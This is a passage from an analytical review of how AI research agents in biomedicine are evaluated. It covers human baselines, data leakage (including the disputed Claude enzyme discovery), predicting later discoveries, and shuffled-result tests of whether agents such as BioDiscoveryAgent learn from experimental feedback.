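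For 11 of these goals, blinded human judges compared the outputs of four AI systems, with no human hypotheses included. Clinical Laboratory International conflates the two exercises when it reports favourable comparisons with human experts in blinded evaluations. The judges ranked the outputs from 1 (best) to 4, and Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36. Four equally good systems would each average 2.5, so the preference for Co-Scientist was slight. It also received the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues caution that these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

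### Drugs chosen by Co-Scientist and by a specialist

Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence than ratings from a language model or a panel. In the leukaemia project, three of the five drugs tested worked, but those three already had some evidence in their favour. Co-Scientist then had to propose drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts chose three of those, and one, KIRA6, was clearly active. The hit rate fell from 60 to 33 per cent, but with only eight drugs in all, chance could easily explain the difference.

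KIRA6's published 18-fold selectivity also applies to only one of the four types of leukaemia cell tested. Halving that type's viability took a dose of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for non-cancerous control cells. The other three types needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so two of them were about five and ten times less sensitive than the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may work best against leukaemias made up of very immature cells.

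Unlike the leukaemia project, a project on liver scarring also tested drugs that a specialist had picked without the AI. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two drugs based on the literature and his own experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs reduced scarring, while neither of Peltz's helped.

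This is close to the right design, since both sides faced the same question and the same test. But the sample is tiny, with one specialist and five drugs. If two of the five drugs were going to work and the labels "human" and "AI" were random, both successes would fall among the AI's three with probability 3/10. The result is encouraging, but experts had also helped select the AI's hypotheses.

### OpenScientist and the ten runs

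OpenScientist is an open-source agent that analyses data and searches the literature in repeated cycles. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) had specialists assess the work of the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four medical case studies. Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026) summarises the later version of the paper in *Nature Medicine*, which has five case studies.

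In one case study, researchers had collected blood samples and brain scans from 325 people to find which blood protein best reveals the plaques of Alzheimer's disease. OpenScientist received the data and the original grant application, and had to carry out the planned analysis. It picked the same protein measure as a separate human analysis, a form of tau called %pTau217, and its accuracy figures were almost identical.

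This agreement came after ten runs, and the team improved the instructions and the data between runs. In earlier runs, OpenScientist read empty spreadsheet cells as zeros, so it counted people without a scan result as free of plaques. It also treated duplicate records as different people and took its threshold for a positive scan from the literature instead of the study plan. The published result, which comes from the final run, shows that OpenScientist can reproduce a competent analysis once specialists have found and removed the pitfalls. A laboratory with a new data set would have to find them without a finished human analysis for comparison.

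In another case study, OpenScientist used the gene activity of 99 patients to propose explanations for the progression of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and then tested them on data from 162 other patients. It confirmed the explanations in the real data. The team also had it test them on scrambled data, in which none of them should hold, and it rejected them. More evaluations could include this check, because a program that tends to confirm whatever it receives would fail it.

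Roberts and colleagues say that the agent took minutes to do analyses that would have taken people weeks to months. They compared the agent's answers with human work, but the human time appears to be an estimate, as it was for Robin.

### Theories by 73 researchers and 25 models

The most thorough comparison comes from social science. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models on the same questions. Participants had to predict which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the estimated share of women among its authors, are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality, and propose a theory to explain the pattern. The answers came from a statistical analysis of a large set of papers, so participants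 could not look them up.

Prediction scores could range from −1 (completely wrong) to 1 (perfect), with 0 equivalent to guessing. On single features, the average model and the average person scored about the same for race (0.416 and 0.411), and the models scored slightly higher for gender (0.624 and 0.578). Predicting how pairs of features work together was harder. The models scored clearly higher than people for race (0.400 and 0.128), and both were close to guessing for gender.

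The result changed when Li and colleagues combined the predictions within each group. For single features in the race task, the pooled human prediction scored 0.584 and the pooled AI prediction 0.475. People made more varied mistakes, which partly cancelled out, while the models tended to make the same ones. The choice of human baseline matters because research groups discuss their ideas, and an AI that beats the average member may still do worse than the group.

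Two senior academics rated a sample of the theories without knowing who had written them, and preferred those from the models. The AI theories were more than twice as long and contained more causal links. Longer theories received higher ratings but did not predict the data any better, so detail swayed the raters even though they were blinded. If Li and colleagues had relied on ratings alone, as many evaluations of AI-generated hypotheses do, they would have considerably overestimated the models' performance.

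After seeing the correct results, the models rewrote their theories more extensively than people did. People revised more when their predictions had been further off, whereas the models' revisions had no clear relation to the size of their errors. It is unknown whether the same holds in biomedicine.

### A randomised trial in a physical laboratory

Randomly assigning people to work with or without AI can show whether AI helps them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues did this with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. The team registered its plan, including the primary endpoint, in advance and kept the investigators unaware of who was in which group.

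Four of the 77 participants in the AI group (5.2 per cent) reached the primary endpoint, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent), which was not a significant difference. With so few successes, the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. A later analysis that pooled the individual tasks estimated that participants with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI may have helped substantially or hindered them slightly.

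The models dated from mid-2025, and current ones might give a different result. The participants were also novices, so the trial provides no evidence about experienced scientists. It is still better designed than anything the makers of Co-Scientist, Robin or Kosmos have published, because its human baseline comes from people who did the work under the same conditions.

### Leakage and the ten-year question

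All of these comparisons assume that there was no leakage, meaning that neither the answer nor strong hints of it were in what the AI was trained on or given. Leakage is a concern in the DREAM comparison because the results of two of the three challenges had been published by 2024. However, the AI won only on the third, the placenta task, whose organisers published in 2025, so leakage is unlikely to explain that win.

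The most famous case concerns antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London studied small pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes and are found, puzzlingly, in many species of bacteria. These elements build their own protein shell but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. According to Google DeepMind, the team took most of a decade to work out that the elements can use tails from different phages and so reach different hosts. Penadés then described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five explanations within two days and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. He asked Google whether it had had access to his computer, and it had not.

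Co-Scientist had access to much of the answer in print. Penadés and colleagues had already reported, in the title of a 2023 paper in *Cell Host & Microbe*, that these elements steal phage tails in order to spread. Le Page (2025), in New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, reported that the system had received this paper along with the question. Penadés told him that all the pieces had been published separately and that Co-Scientist had put them together. The remaining step was to propose that the elements steal tails from the phages of several species.

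That step was still worth taking, and the researchers had not found it obvious, but it is much smaller than the discovery as a whole. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine made a similar point in *Nature*, quoted by Clinical Laboratory International. He wrote that the confirmed hypotheses of both Co-Scientist and Robin largely recombine published facts.

Comparing two days with ten years would still be flawed even if nothing had leaked, because the team spent much of its decade proving the answer with experiments, while Co-Scientist only proposed it. A fair comparison would use the time between when the researchers first had the 2023 findings and when they first thought of the explanation. Nobody has reported that interval, which may have been anywhere from hours to years.

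### The disputed enzyme system

A dispute in September 2026 raises a harder question about leakage, because the possible source was the researchers' own conversations with AI. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model made the discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and selected 20 for closer study. Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months.

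One agent found a row of short, repeated DNA sequences in phages, next to genes for an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA and for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the new system ART. Its function is unknown, and the results had not been peer reviewed when the company announced them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the claim of novelty depends on the repeats and the unknown protein.

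A few days later, a biologist named Mestre at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing their research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* adds that the team had worked on the system for four years without publishing and had regularly used Anthropic's models for three. Mestre did not claim to know that Claude had learned from these conversations, but thought it important to raise the possibility. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input.

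Nobody outside the company can currently check this reply, but some circumstances support it. The agents directly searched the database that held the DNA sequences, so Claude could have found the pattern without any hint. Anthropic's chief executive also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that anyone looking in the right place could have found such systems.

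Anthropic could test for leakage by questioning the model without giving it access to the database. If the model could describe the repeats and the unknown protein beside that enzyme, it must have learned about them in training. Failure to do so would weaken the case for leakage, although a model may have picked up a hint about where to look without being able to state it. Repeating the search with a model from before Mestre's first conversations would be less informative, because a model more than three years old might fail only because it is less capable.

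Even if Claude worked entirely independently, its 21 hours cannot be compared with Mestre's four years. The 21 hours cover a search that ended with a list of candidates, and there is no public record of how much of the four years went into the equivalent search.

### Predicting later discoveries

Another way to guard against leakage is to give an AI only what scientists had published up to a certain date and test whether it predicts what they published afterwards. The answers did not exist at the cutoff, and later papers provide many of them for free.

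Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, built a system called ForeSCITE for this purpose. It starts from about three million conclusions of biomedical papers and converts each into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. It sorts the conclusions into 407 subject areas and calculates, for each area, the direction d in which newer conclusions differ from older ones. To make a prediction, it takes an existing conclusion x and moves it a chosen distance α in that direction:

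x′ = x + α·d

A language model then turns the new numbers x′ back into a sentence, which serves as a hypothesis.

Chang and colleagues scored the hypotheses by looking for pairs of biomedical terms, such as a gene and a disease, that no earlier conclusion in their collection had mentioned together. They then counted how many appeared together after the cutoff. ForeSCITE did better than five other methods based on language models. Larger steps produced more new pairs, but the share that later appeared in print was highest for steps of intermediate size.

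The score needs a careful baseline. Pairs drawn at random later appeared in print 0.00095 per cent of the time. When the draw favoured terms that already occurred in many pairs, the share rose to 0.689 per cent, about 700 times as high. A method can therefore appear to predict well just by naming popular genes and common diseases. A later paper that mentions both terms also doesn't necessarily support the hypothesis, since it may report no connection between them.

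Chang and colleagues therefore also asked two cell biologists to review hypotheses about CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. ForeSCITE generated 1,465 hypotheses, and GPT-5 selected the 240 it rated most novel. The biologists judged 37 of those both novel and plausible, which is 15 per cent of those they read and 2.5 per cent of those ForeSCITE generated.

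A cutoff date also doesn't fully exclude later findings. The language model may have been trained on papers published after the cutoff, in which case it can recall their results instead of predicting them. Much of the research published after a cutoff was already under way before it, and visible in conference talks, patents and clinical trial registries.

AI agents in a Stanford project proposed a lung cancer treatment whose basic idea was already public. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that a large group of agents, limited to information from before January 2025, suggested an antibody that carries a toxic drug to cells with the protein B7-H3. The article says that in August 2025 a pharmaceutical company independently developed the same strategy, and its drug received breakthrough designation, a status the FDA uses to speed up promising treatments. The description fits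 Daiichi Sankyo's ifinatamab deruxtecan, which entered human trials in 2019, more than five years before the agents' cutoff. The agents therefore did not predict the strategy, though they may have added a new reason for it.

Tests of this kind also reward agreement with other scientists, because a good hypothesis counts as a failure if nobody pursues it, while a fashionable one that many laboratories are about to test is likely to count as a success. Developers could avoid the leakage and part of this bias by publishing dated predictions now, alongside predictions by human specialists, and paying an independent laboratory to test a random sample from each.

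## Learning from the results of experiments

Laboratory tests of an AI's first proposals show how good its initial guesses are. Researchers usually then study the results and decide what to test next, often several times over. An AI may do well over many rounds because it learns from each one, or because it started with a lot of knowledge and keeps working down a good list.

If early results don't improve the AI's later choices, the laboratory has no reason to wait for them and could run every experiment at once, in the time one round takes.

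### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a project's progress against the number of experiments done. Progress can mean the best result so far, such as the highest yield of a protein, or the number of hits found.

The curve of the best result so far rises even when nobody learns anything. Suppose the possible recipes for making a protein give yields spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a robot picks recipes at random. The expected best yield after n tests is 100 × n/(n + 1), which is 50 after one test, 90 after nine and 99 after 99. On a graph this looks like a fast learner approaching the limit, although the robot has learned nothing. A count of hits also rises in a straight line under random choice.

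Hits per round can fall even when an AI is learning, because an AI usually tests its best ideas early. Learning makes the number fall more slowly, so researchers need a second curve that shows how it would have fallen without learning.

### The acceleration factor and the enhancement factor

There are two common ways to compare an AI's curve with that of a reference method. One is the acceleration factor, introduced earlier: at a factor of 3, the AI needs a third as many experiments to reach the same result. The other is the enhancement factor, which compares their results after the same number of experiments n:

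enhancement factor(n) = the AI's result after n experiments / the reference method's result after n experiments

If lower is better, as with costs, the fraction is the other way up. The two factors can give very different impressions of the same project, as in this invented example:

| Experiments done | Best yield, reference method | Best yield, AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 90 |
| 20 | 75 | 95 |
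| 40 | 84 | 97 |
| 80 | 90 | 99 |

The AI reaches a yield of 90 after 10 experiments and the reference method after 80, so the acceleration factor is 8. After 80 experiments, the AI's yield is 99 and the reference method's is 90, so the enhancement factor is only 1.1. If each experiment costs $10,000 and a yield of 90 is good enough, the AI saves $700,000. If experiments are cheap and the laboratory will run all 80 anyway, the AI adds nine points of yield. The acceleration factor is undefined for a yield of 95, because the reference method never reaches that yield.

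When results improve steeply, the acceleration factor can be small even though the enhancement factor is large. Suppose both methods make a molecule bind ten times as strongly with every ten experiments, and the AI is ten experiments ahead. The reference method needs 60 experiments to match the AI's result after 50, so the acceleration factor is 1.2. But after 60 experiments each, the AI's molecule binds ten times as strongly as the reference method's, so the enhancement factor is 10.

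Both factors also depend on the reference method. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji and colleagues, 2025), a review of self-driving laboratories in materials research, found a median acceleration factor of 6. A factor of 6 over random choice would be of little use to a laboratory whose staff never choose tests at random. A tougher reference is Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method that fits a model to the results so far and picks tests where the predicted result is good or very uncertain.

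Few studies compare AI with people at learning from experimental results. *Agentic supervision of iterative assay design in high-throughput regulatory genomics* reports that an AI agent beat a set of human-designed strategies at choosing which DNA sequences to test for their effect on gene activity. However, the study used a computer model in place of laboratory experiments, and it did not compare the agent with people who could change course after each round.

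The acceleration factor also depends on which experiments are counted. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, recommend reporting attempted actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. If the reference method needs 90 experiments and a robot needs 30 valid ones, the factor is 3, but it drops to 2 if the robot had to attempt 45 to get them. They prefer to judge robotic laboratories by the strength of their evidence rather than by a single acceleration factor.

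### Hiding the results

The most direct way to find out whether an AI learns from experimental results is to run the same project twice, once with the true results and once with the results hidden. If the AI does equally well both times, it did not use the results.

To test whether an AI learns from experimental results, researchers can remove them, so that the AI sees which candidates it has tested but not which ones worked. They can also shuffle them, so that the AI sees the right number of hits attached to the wrong candidates. Shuffling keeps the amount and format of the information the same, but an AI that relies on the results will pursue the wrong candidates and may do worse than it would with no results. A drop in performance after shuffling therefore shows that the AI responds to results, but the drop can be larger than the benefit of true results.

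Most teams run this test on old data. When the AI picks a gene, a program looks up what happened when somebody tested that gene years ago. Teams can therefore afford to repeat a project many times, but the published results may have been in the AI's training data.

### BioDiscoveryAgent

Much of the evidence comes from CRISPR screens. Researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch genes off or turn them up, one at a time, and look for hits, the genes that cause a particular change in the cells. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and testing all of them is often too expensive.

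*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) let language models choose the genes. In each of five rounds, the agent named 128 genes and received their measurements. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found 21 per cent more hits than the best Bayesian optimisation method, averaged over six data sets, or about 17 more per data set. The lead grew to 46 per cent when the team excluded genes that are essential to the cell, which show up as hits in almost any screen. One data set was unpublished, to guard against leakage.

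The agent's lead was largest in the early rounds, when Bayesian optimisation had little data to work with and the language model could rely on what it had read. Good initial guesses would produce this pattern even without learning from the results. Roohani and colleagues point out that the agent chose very different genes for different data sets, which suggests that it responded to the task and the results. But each data set came with its own description, which alone could explain the different choices.

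In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) gave BioDiscoveryAgent shuffled results on five data sets. Running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found an average of 53.1 hits with the true results and 54.1 with the shuffled ones. Two much smaller open models also did slightly better with shuffled results. On one data set, the team could not reproduce the agent's original performance and found 31.6 hits instead of 60.7, possibly because the model had changed in the meantime.

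Gupta and colleagues also compared the two smaller models with two standard statistical methods. The better method beat the agent in nine of ten comparisons. Apart from the experimental results, the methods' only information about the genes came from the language model's own internal representation of them, so they could do better only by using information in the results that the agents missed.

### A newer model learns more

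Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, came to a different conclusion. The team, at the biotechnology company Owkin, used data from Cell Painting, a method that stains the parts of a cell with fluorescent dyes and uses software to measure thousands of image features, such as the texture of the nucleus. For each of ten features, the agent had to find genes whose loss changes that feature. It could test 1,000 of about 8,000 genes, in ten rounds of 100, and the team repeated each search ten times.

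With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent found an average of 29.3 hits when it saw the results and 20.4 when it did not, a gain of 44 per cent. With shuffled results it found 18.4, slightly fewer than with no results, as one would expect if it was following false leads.

The paper's headline gain of 53 per cent matches the result of a more elaborate agent, which found 31.4 hits. For each gene tested, this agent also received data on which other features had changed most, and it kept a list of hypotheses with a confidence level for each. Part of its gain therefore came from more detailed measurements and better note-keeping.

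Even the simpler agent had some help in finding patterns. After each round, software identified the most common opening letters in the names of the successful genes and added them to the instructions. Related genes tend to have similar names. ATP6V1A and ATP6V1B2, for example, code for parts of the same molecular pump. The experimental results helped most where the hits belonged to such families. They raised the number of hits from 17 to 43 for one feature, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 for another.

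The slightly older Sonnet 4.5 gained much less from the results, with 21.8 hits compared with 20.1. About 45 per cent of the genes it proposed were real and from the right families but not on its list of available genes, so software replaced them with random ones. Sonnet 4.5 may have drawn sensible conclusions from the results but lost much of the benefit by proposing genes it could not test. The share of unavailable genes fell to 9 per cent with Sonnet 4.6, although Wainrib and colleagues caution that the newer model may also be better in other ways.

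The enhancement factor again depends heavily on the choice of reference. The 29.3 hits give a factor of 2.7 over random choice and 1.5 over a version of Bayesian optimisation that the team deliberately kept simple. The factor is 1.4 over the same agent without results, and only this comparison measures learning.

### The test on 20 CRISPR screens

In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from several companies. The team, at the drug company Genentech, built a benchmark called AssayBench-Loop from 1,389 past CRISPR screens and reserved 20 of the more recent ones for the final test. The AI again chooses 100 genes in each of ten rounds. Its score is an enhancement factor, the number of hits it finds divided by the number expected from random choice. When the team hid the results, it still gave the AI the list of genes already tested.

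| Data | Model | How the results were hidden | With true results | With results hidden | Gain from true results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five gene data sets (hits) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Shuffled | 53.1 | 54.1 | −2% |
| Cell Painting (hits) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | 21.8 | 20.1 | 8% |
| Cell Painting (hits) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not given | 29.3 | 20.4 | 44% |
| Cell Painting (hits) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shuffled | 29.3 | 18.4 | 59% |
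| 20 CRISPR screens (score) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Removed | 4.71 | 4.38 | 8% |
| 20 CRISPR screens (score) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Removed | 3.86 | 3.55 | 9% |
| 20 CRISPR screens (score) | GLM-5.1 | Removed | 4.00 | 3.65 | 10% |
| 20 CRISPR screens (score) | Kimi K2.6 | Removed | 3.00 | 2.72 | 10% |
| 20 CRISPR screens (score) | Qwen3.6-27B | Removed | 2.65 | 2.32 | 14% |

All five models tested on the CRISPR screens did slightly better when they could see experimental results. In a screen with 200 hits, Gemini 3.1 Pro would find about 49 with the results and 46 without them. It had about nine-tenths of its advantage over random choice without seeing any results.

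Sonnet 4.5's gain of 8 per cent is as large as Gemini's. Wainrib and colleagues treated it as no effect because it was not statistically significant, while Edwards and colleagues concluded from similar gains across several models that language models do learn from results. The effect sizes in the studies therefore differ less than their summaries suggest, except for Sonnet 4.6's gain of 44 per cent. Edwards and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6, but they report its score only when it was given the results, so the model can't be compared on both tasks.

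One likely reason for the difference is the models' prior knowledge of each task. Without experimental results, Sonnet 4.6 found less than twice as many hits as random choice on the Cell Painting task, whereas Gemini found over four times as many on the CRISPR screens. Few papers discuss which genes alter the texture of a nucleus, so there was more left to learn from the Cell Painting experiments. Software that highlighted promising gene names also helped the Cell Painting agent.

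The choice of CRISPR screens also favours prior knowledge. Edwards and colleagues included only screens where a good language model could predict some of the hits from the description alone. The screens date from 2022 and 2023, well before the release of the tested models, and a model that had read the published hits during training would have little need for feedback. Both factors probably make feedback look less valuable than it would be on a new question.

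### Training a model to use results

A model can learn more from experimental results if its training rewards it for doing so. Edwards and colleagues trained a small model, AssayFormer, on 1,349 older screens. In the last stage of training, they rewarded it for each hit it found beyond what a version without access to the results would have found. AssayFormer therefore applies what it learned from earlier problems and also learns within a single project.

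In one test screen, 24 of the first 300 genes were hits. With the results for those genes as input, AssayFormer found 11 hits among the next 100 genes, compared with 7 without them. It starts worse than a good language model because it has little information about biology beyond the old screens, but it keeps improving while the language model's progress levels off.

The team therefore combined the two in a system called AssayLoop. A language model picks the genes in the first three rounds, and AssayFormer picks them in the remaining seven. With Gemini as the language model, AssayLoop scored 5.67, compared with 4.71 for Gemini alone and 4.83 for AssayFormer alone. It found 27.7 per cent of the hits after testing about 5 per cent of the genes. The team also trained a language model, AssayLLM, in a similar way. Its score rose from 2.65 to 3.69, still well below AssayFormer's.

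The benchmark also included the elaborate agent from the Cell Painting study and a method proposed by Gupta and colleagues, in which a language model names a few promising genes and a simple program tests their closest relatives. Both had done well in their developers' own tests, but here they scored 2.76 and 2.39 respectively, far below Gemini with an ordinary prompt. The scores also depend on the language model inside each system, but they are a reason to be wary of methods that have performed well only on data their developers chose.

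None of these studies involved new experiments. Each gene in the old data has one fixed outcome, but repeating a test in a real laboratory sometimes gives a different result. An AI that changes its plans after every result could do worse in a laboratory than on a benchmark.

### Aptamers over three rounds

Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments for *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*. Aptamers are short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a particular protein. They are quick to test because a machine can synthesise the DNA without growing cells. Each round of experiments took about ten days and cost around $3 per candidate.

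The team, mostly from Google, had AI agents design about 1,000 candidates in each of three rounds. The targets were thrombin, which helps blood clot, and myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. The table shows how many of the newly designed candidates bound to their target.

| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0 of 167 (0%) | 54 of 208 (26.0%) | 131 of 311 (42.1%) |
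| Myoglobin | 20 of 196 (10.2%) | 9 of 244 (3.7%) | 184 of 549 (33.5%) |

The myoglobin results suggest that feedback made a difference. In the second round, the agents relied heavily on G-quadruplexes, which are compact folds made of four strands. The team tested 89 binders against other proteins, and 72 bound to those as well. An analysis agent traced the problem to the G-quadruplexes, which made up 97 per cent of the nonspecific binders. For the third round, the agents switched most of the candidates to other shapes, which produced 180 of the 184 hits.

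The agents could have got little of this information from existing software. Cutts and colleagues tried 12 computer-generated scores on the third-round myoglobin candidates, and ten predicted binding at best marginally better than chance. The two useful scores measured how stably the DNA folds and did not take the target protein into account.

The rise from 0 to 42 per cent for thrombin is harder to interpret because the AI system also changed. Google's Co-Scientist produced the ideas for the first round, and a specialised agent with more tools produced them for the other two. The first thrombin designs failed because the part of each strand meant to bind the protein stuck to the primers, the sections at the strand's ends that are needed to copy it. The specialised agent might have avoided this mistake without feedback. The team could test this by having the agent design a first round, or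 a third round with the earlier results hidden.

A higher hit rate also doesn't guarantee that the best result will be better. In follow-up tests of eight thrombin candidates, the strongest binders were adapted from published aptamers. They reached half of their maximum binding at concentrations between about 25 and 133 nanomolar. The entirely new designs bound much more weakly, needing more than 1,000 nanomolar to reach half of their maximum.

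Researchers usually find aptamers by starting with at least 10 trillion random strands and running 8 to 15 rounds of selection for the ones that bind. The agents tested only about 4,400 strands, so their acceleration factor would be over two billion if measured in candidates. It would be about 3 to 5 if measured in rounds. The first figure is meaningless because the random strands share a test tube, so their number has little to do with the amount of work. The second would be fair only if both methods produced equally good aptamers.

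### GPT-5 and 36,000 reactions

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project in February 2026. GPT-5 designed recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the machinery of cells but no living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested the recipes in more than 36,000 reactions, run in six rounds over six months. The final cost of making the protein was 40 per cent lower than with the best earlier process.

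Part of the saving may come from the number of tests. With an average of 6,000 reactions per round, random variations on a good recipe would probably have produced some improvement. GPT-5 also received new tools and research papers between rounds. A paper that describes a cheaper ingredient can lower the cost in the next round even if the model doesn't use its earlier results. The learning curve doesn't separate these effects from the effect of learning from experiments.

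To separate the causes, the companies would have had to run the project in four versions, with and without the results and with and without the new tools and papers. Suppose the earlier process costs $100 per unit of protein and the four versions reach these costs (all invented except for the 40 per cent saving):

| | Without new tools and papers | With new tools and papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results hidden | $90 | $75 |
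| Results shown | $80 | $60 |

Testing many recipes, guided only by what the model already knew, saves $10. Learning from the results saves another $10 without the new tools and papers, or $15 with them, because a model that has read the right papers can make more sense of its data. Learning from results would then account for between a quarter and three-eighths of the total saving of $40. No single percentage would be correct, because $5 of the saving requires both the results and the new tools and papers.

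A human-led control arm would test whether GPT-5 chose better experiments than specialists would have. The specialists would get the same robots, papers, starting recipe and number of reactions, but would not see GPT-5's results. If they also cut the cost by 40 per cent, the saving would be due to the automated laboratory and the large number of reactions. If they cut it by only 20 per cent, GPT-5 would have an enhancement factor of 80/60, or 1.33. If they needed nine rounds to save 40 per cent, GPT-5's acceleration factor would be 1.5, counted in rounds.

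Such a comparison need not cost more. In each round, the laboratory could give 2,000 reactions to GPT-5 with the results, 2,000 to GPT-5 without them and 2,000 to the specialists, for a total of 36,000 over six rounds. Each arm would have less data to learn from, and the final recipe might be a little more expensive. Smaller projects could also include a comparison arm. Robin's second round, for example, found a stronger drug than its first, but without a comparison arm nobody can tell whether the first round's results led to the improvement.

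## Learning that carries over from one research problem to the next

Scientists bring what they learned on one project to the next. A language model doesn't change when people use it, so unless someone saves the lessons or alters the model, it starts each project with the same knowledge it had at the start of the last one.

Transfer means better performance on a new task because of what was learned on earlier, different tasks. An AI system can improve from one project to the next by keeping notes, training further on experimental results, or replacing its model with a newer one.

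### Notes, further training and replacement

An agent can record which settings worked, which steps failed and what probably went wrong. It can also store whole procedures, often as computer code. When the next project starts, software searches these records and adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions. A lesson is available within minutes, and people can read, correct or delete it. However, a short note leaves out most of what happened, and the search may miss the entry that matters. A wrong explanation in the notes can also mislead later projects.

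In further training, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts past experimental results better. The weights can store patterns that nobody could write down, such as a weak relationship among thousands of genes. Further training needs a large set of results and usually takes days or weeks. Training on one kind of task can also make a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Nobody can find an individual lesson in the weights to check it.

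A newer model has typically been trained on more recent text and trained better in reasoning and programming. Developers release one every few months, and the laboratory has to do almost nothing to get these improvements. But the new model includes none of the laboratory's own experience unless the laboratory published it or kept notes. Instructions tuned for the old model may also stop working. The team that failed to reproduce BioDiscoveryAgent's performance on one data set suspected that a change like this was the cause.

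### Comparing an experienced copy with a fresh one

Researchers can test whether learning carries over by giving the same new problem to two copies of an AI system, only one of which has the notes or training from earlier projects. Both copies get the same number of experiments, the same computing power and the same published papers. The earlier projects must not contain the answer to the new problem, and the researchers should repeat the comparison on many problems, since the notes or training may happen to suit any single one.

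The two learning curves also show what kind of advantage the experience provides. In this invented example, both copies search for genes that affect a disease:

| Experiments done | Hits, fresh copy | Hits, experienced copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 14 |
| 200 | 18 | 24 |
| 300 | 28 | 34 |

The experienced copy is six hits ahead of the fresh copy after 100 experiments and still six ahead after 300. Because the gap did not widen, the copy's experience gave it better first guesses but did not help it learn faster from new results. The experienced copy reaches 28 hits after about 240 experiments and the fresh copy after 300, so the experienced copy's acceleration factor is about 1.25 (300/240).

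A third copy, given notes from unrelated projects, would be a useful control. If it did as well as the experienced copy, the benefit would come from something general, such as reminders to check the units, rather than knowledge of the biology.

Lessons from one problem can also mislead agents on the next. In the aptamer project described earlier, the agents learned to avoid G-quadruplexes because these folds stuck to many proteins besides myoglobin. The best-known aptamer for thrombin, the project's other target, is itself a G-quadruplex. An agent that applied the myoglobin lesson to thrombin would have rejected a shape that works.

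### Notes from a robot's trials

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test, although mostly outside biology. The system controls a robot arm that prepares chemical solutions. After each trial, a language model condenses the record into notes about settings, strategy and unsafe actions. One note, for example, is to add about 8 grams of acid to a solution with a pH of 7.74 before measuring again. The team reports that the system cut the time needed to adjust a solution's pH by 48.2 per cent. This result comes from practice at one kind of task, so it doesn't show that the notes would help with a different one.

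The larger experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does tasks such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. The agent started with no notes and built them up as it worked through 500 tasks. It completed 91.4 per cent of them within 20 steps, while the same model with the same style of instructions but no notes completed 76.2 per cent. Both had equal budgets and the notes were the only addition, so the experiment does compare an experienced copy with a fresh one. But ALFWorld's tasks are variations on six basic types, so lessons carry over much more easily than they would between, say, liver scarring and leukaemia.

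The notes helped weaker models most. On a separate set of 134 tasks, they raised the success rate of a small Qwen model by 8.2 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, which already did well, gained less. Deleting notes that had not proved useful did no visible harm. LabEvolver had 281 notes at the end of the 500 tasks. A rival system that stored a procedure for every task had 1,177, and its completion rate was 3.8 percentage points lower.

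### ProtoPilot and two failed steps

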